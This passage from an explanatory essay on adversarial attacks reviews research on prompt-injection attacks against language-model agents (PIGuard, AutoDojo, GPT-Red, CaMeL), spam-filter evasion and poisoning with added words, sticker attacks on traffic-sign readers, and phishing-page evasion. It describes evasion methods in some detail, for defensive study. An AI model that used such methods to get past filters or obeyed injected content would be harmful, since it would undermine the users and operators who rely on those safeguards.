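Ma and colleagues argue that if a developer trained PIGuard on the injections that beat it, AutoDojo would run again on the improved filter. Because the attacker can always respond to the latest defence, they doubt that any defence based on recognising malicious content can succeed, and they favour restrictions instead.

Their evidence is strong for small, separate filters. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 26.0% of the time after only two rounds of rewriting, and 30.8% after twelve. The argument is weaker for a model that has learned to resist injections itself. Such a model also judges content, but it can compare that content with the user's request and detect that a search result should not be asking for a password. In the replica competition, GPT-Red could test its injections on the finished GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it still succeeded less than 4% of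 the time.

Even the AutoDojo results suggest that the model matters as much as the added defence. With no added defence, 1.8% of the adapted attacks succeeded against an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agent completed 70.2% of its tasks. Adding CaMeL reduced those figures to 0.5% and 40.4%. For that model, CaMeL stopped a few attacks from a fairly weak attacker but also kept the agent from completing many of its tasks.

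However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could revise an injection against GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished model. Training a new attacker is how researchers defeated the Go programs, which had also resisted every earlier attacker. The attacker's success also rose repeatedly during self-play, which is another reason to expect new kinds of injection. The claim that the last mover always wins is therefore too strong on present evidence, but OpenAI's results don't refute it.

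Training also can't help the agent detect a forged bill that looks exactly like a real one, just as it couldn't help the lender tell identical applicants apart. The agent then needs information from outside the bill, such as a list of approved accounts or the user's confirmation. Requiring such a check for payments and other actions that are hard to undo is probably worthwhile even with a well-trained model, but applying controls as strict as CaMeL's to every task would often prevent the agent from doing its job.

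## Spam filters and traffic-sign readers: contests in deployed systems

In most of the image, Go and agent experiments, the attackers were researchers. People have attacked spam filters for a living for more than twenty years. Attacks on traffic-sign readers have come mostly from researchers, but recent tests on ordinary cars show that an attack can be much less effective against a finished product than against a model alone.

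### How a word-weight filter adds up evidence

By 2003 many spam filters used naive Bayes. Such a filter compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It treats the words as independent (hence "naive") and multiplies the ratios to get the odds that a message is spam. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of word weights, so the filter is a linear model like the lender's formula.

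The figures here are invented:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Weight (logarithm of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 3.69 |
| discount | 15% | 3% | 5 | 1.61 |
| order | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.69 |
| Tuesday | 1% | 10% | 1/10 | −2.30 |
| thesis | 0.1% | 3% | 1/30 | −3.40 |

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and the filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed 10 to 1, a total weight of 2.30. A message with the first three words has a weight of 5.99, or odds of 400 to 1, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "Tuesday" and "thesis" at the bottom, the weight falls to 0.29, or odds of 1.3 to 1, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

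To do this, the spammer has to know which words the filter scores as innocent. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped popularise these filters, argued in December 2002 that spammers couldn't find out, because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms they use at work, which differ for every recipient.

### Guessing and testing innocent words

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free spam filter POPFile, tested this argument in 2004. He reports in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that adding random words to a short spam message hardly ever worked, with only 0.04% of the altered messages getting through. Another attack used feedback from a "web bug" in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message. A second filter then learned which added words had appeared in successful messages. After 10,000 messages to one user,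 this produced a short list of words that would get spam through.

The list included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion of the test, one participant guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Such a list would be of little use against anyone else. The same participant described an easier trick, sending the spam as a reply to something the victim had posted on a public mailing list. The reply quotes the whole post, so the victim's own words make the message look innocent. But the spammer has to prepare each message separately, and such replies sell very little.

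A filter shared by many users is an easier target. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek attacked two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes. The other used logistic regression, which fits all the word weights together, and it missed 31% less spam. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

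| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| The first innocent words found by testing | 59 | 20 | about 3,100 and 4,300 |
| The most innocent words found by testing | 29 | 9 | about 62,000 and 69,000 |

The figures in the first row are for the best source of ordinary English in each case, and a spammer wouldn't know in advance which source that was. With the worst source, the attack needed 257 and 735 words. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them.

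The tests relied on a message that the filter only just blocked. The attacker found one by starting with a legitimate message and changing it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocked it. Adding any innocent word to that message would get it through, so each further test message showed whether one word was innocent. The filter returned only "spam" or "not spam", so this took far more queries than recovering a linear model's weights from exact scores. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for a spammer with ten million emails to deliver, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

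The logistic regression filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but much easier to beat for an attacker who could test messages against it, because it gave some words very large weights. Shrinking the weights forced the attacker to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

### Filters that expect tampering

A filter can also be designed to allow for the spammer's response. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message involves some loss to the spammer. The spammer finds the changes that get the message through with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of delivering the message. For each incoming message, the improved filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this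 one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could make up to 20 changes.

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

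The improved filter blocked at most one legitimate message, while the ordinary filter blocked two. But the improved filter used the spammer's exact penalty for each change, and the spammer planned the attack against the ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, they never reached a stable outcome. Words that spammers added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate mail again, and spammers went back to them. Björkegren and colleagues later found a similar cycle when they simulated repeated retraining of scores based on phone use.

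Frequent retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found. Under their strongest attack, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and logistic regression over 99% less. After retraining on 5,000 recent messages, in which the spam contained the words that the attack had added, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The attackers didn't look for new words after the retraining, so the test shows only that retraining repairs the damage from a known list of words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

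Retraining also gives spammers a way to poison the filter. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Henry Stern and colleagues, who added common English words to the spam used for training. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% because the filter had learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

### Beyond the words

Spammers could avoid word weights by sending an email that contained an image and no words, the first trick in a list compiled by Graham-Cumming (2003). Defenders learned to recognise image spam, but they were still judging the content of the message, which a spammer can change with almost no effort.

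Mail services also rely on evidence that is harder to fake, using three standards to check who sent a message. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, and DMARC lets the owner specify how receiving services should handle messages that fail these checks. A spammer can register a domain and sign every message correctly, so authentication doesn't show that a sender is honest, but it lets the service keep a record of how each domain has behaved. Spammers who register a new domain start without a good record, though they can exploit someone else's by breaking into that person's account, until recipients complain.

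Those complaints also provide fresh labels for retraining. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to use all three standards and to keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%. When it announced the rules in 2023, Google said Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, up to about 15 million a day could have got through.

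Facebook's defence against spam posts shows how such checks fit together. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, describe four layers:

1. The system looks for signs that a program, rather than a person, is acting.
2. It checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. It looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
4. Only then do classifiers judge the content of the post.

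A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit. These features make the attack by repeated testing much harder, because the first layer stops rapid queries and the responses to the rest are hard to interpret. Some of the protection comes from secrecy, which only delayed gaming of Colombia's poverty score. But a spammer who knew all four layers would still need a convincing account and have to post slowly.

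### Stickers on stop signs

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made an image classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had computed the pattern to work from many distances and angles, and it fooled the classifier in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. A related attack of theirs hid stop signs from object detectors, which have to find a sign in a scene before they can read it.

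These experiments attacked research models, but in 2019 *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign reader in one commercial car under real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars of the 2023 and 2024 model years from leading brands in the United States in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in 2025). They used RP2 and two later attacks meant to hide a sign from the car. They couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they computed each attack on two public models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times.

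The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still read altered speed-limit signs correctly. The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with the 51.6% reported in the original papers when their attacks were transferred to other research models.

### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the success rate was low partly because the cars remembered signs they had already detected. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars displayed the sign as if it were still there. A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches, so an attack that hides the sign has to work for the whole approach.

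Suppose a car approaches a sign for five seconds, can recognise it within one second, and remembers any sign it has recognised. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling the car in each second, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Memory helps an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

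When Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to attacks made with full knowledge of the research models, RP2's success rate at hiding stop signs fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another attack had estimated success rates of 45.1% for hiding signs and 87.6% for creating false ones. The researchers didn't test false signs on the four cars, so the low success rate of 6.7% doesn't cover what may be the easier attack.

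Memory doesn't explain why the results differed between cars, since the car that resisted all six attacks lacked it and the car that was fooled had it. Wang and colleagues can't say why the fooled car was more vulnerable than research models, but suggest its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or used an older design.

The calculation also assumes that success in one second is independent of success in the next. But each test on a real car gave the same result all three times, which suggests that an attack that works on a particular car tends to keep working. If so, the formula underestimates the danger.

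The low speed of the test probably helped the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach took more than 20 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so the cars had far more chances to recognise the sign than they would on a road. The tests are good evidence that published attacks don't transfer reliably to commercial cars, but weaker evidence that a car would recognise an altered sign at normal speed.

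### What real attackers do

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether criminals use methods from the research literature. They found 100 evasive pages among those that had left a commercial phishing detector unsure.

Some of the 100 pages combined several simple methods. 25 pages showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left out the name. Many of these changes interfere with software that reads text in images, as the noise in image spam did. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone computed a gradient to make these pages, though they accept they can't prove it.

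A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only pages the detector classified with low confidence. A skilled attacker would aim to have a page classified as harmless with high confidence, and the analysts would not have seen such pages.

Other evidence supports this. A search of a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that computing an adversarial input costs less than building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

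An attacker without gradients can still be effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could make random changes to a file and keep whichever work best. In a 2021 contest described by Apruzzese and colleagues, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, so a cap of 1,000 queries would not have stopped three of them. The winners, two specialists, used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. One person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries.

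The 2022 findings may not last, because they depend on how much skilled work an attack takes. Language-model agents can already break some published image defences without human help.

### When system design can replace a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies should protect the system around a model instead of making the model robust. The history of spam filtering supports their argument, but some of its premises are much stronger than others.

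They say that adversarial training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. That seems too high for image classifiers, for which other researchers report 3 to 30 times. They also say, correctly, that robust image classifiers lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. That claim looks weaker for language models, since OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 against injections left its ordinary abilities intact.

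They then argue that **attacks are too rare** to justify this cost. If a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every error costs the same, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 × 1%, or 0.95 percentage points, of accuracy. This ignores the cost of training. Raff and colleagues concede that equal costs are unrealistic, because a fraudster may move a loan abroad while an honest borrower approved by mistake may repay some of it. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error and a share p of inputs are attacks, their equation gives an acceptable loss of

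0.95pk / (1 − p + pk).

With p still at 1%, this is 8.7 points if an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, and 48 points if it costs a hundred times as much. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on a ratio that most companies would have to guess. The model also overstates the benefit of robust models, since it assumes they do as well on attacks as on ordinary inputs. And it assumes the share of attacks is fixed, although attackers who find an easy target will come back.

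Another premise is that **attackers lack the knowledge they need** or have easier options. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. The premise is convincing for a model that stays on a company's own servers, but it fails for one that the attacker can buy or download, such as antivirus software, a car's sign reader or GenCast. Raff and colleagues describe such a case, in which researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found text that it associated with harmless programs and added that text to malicious ones. They accept that robust methods were among the only workable defences. They also cite transfer attacks that succeed at most 33% of the time when the attacker has imperfect knowledge, though even that rate would give a defender little protection against an attacker who can try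 many times.

Finally, they claim that other measures can stop the attack, such as making users register or pay before querying a model, adding human-written rules, retraining so that attacks go out of date, and checking a random sample of predictions by hand. In one of their cases, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have addressed the fraud better than a more robust face recogniser. Restricting what a language-model agent may do with untrusted text follows the same principle.

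These measures work when the operator controls who can submit inputs or has a second source of information. Suspending an account can't stop someone from altering a road sign, and a driver can't wait for a manual check. A car could compare what its camera sees with a map, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested did so. Such a check would also have to allow for new and temporary signs missing from the map.

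Raff and colleagues support their case with eight incidents and a table of risks based on their own judgement. They have therefore shown that companies should consider system design first, but not how often design will be enough. They still recommend robust models for the most exposed systems of banks, governments and companies whose models are built into other firms' products.
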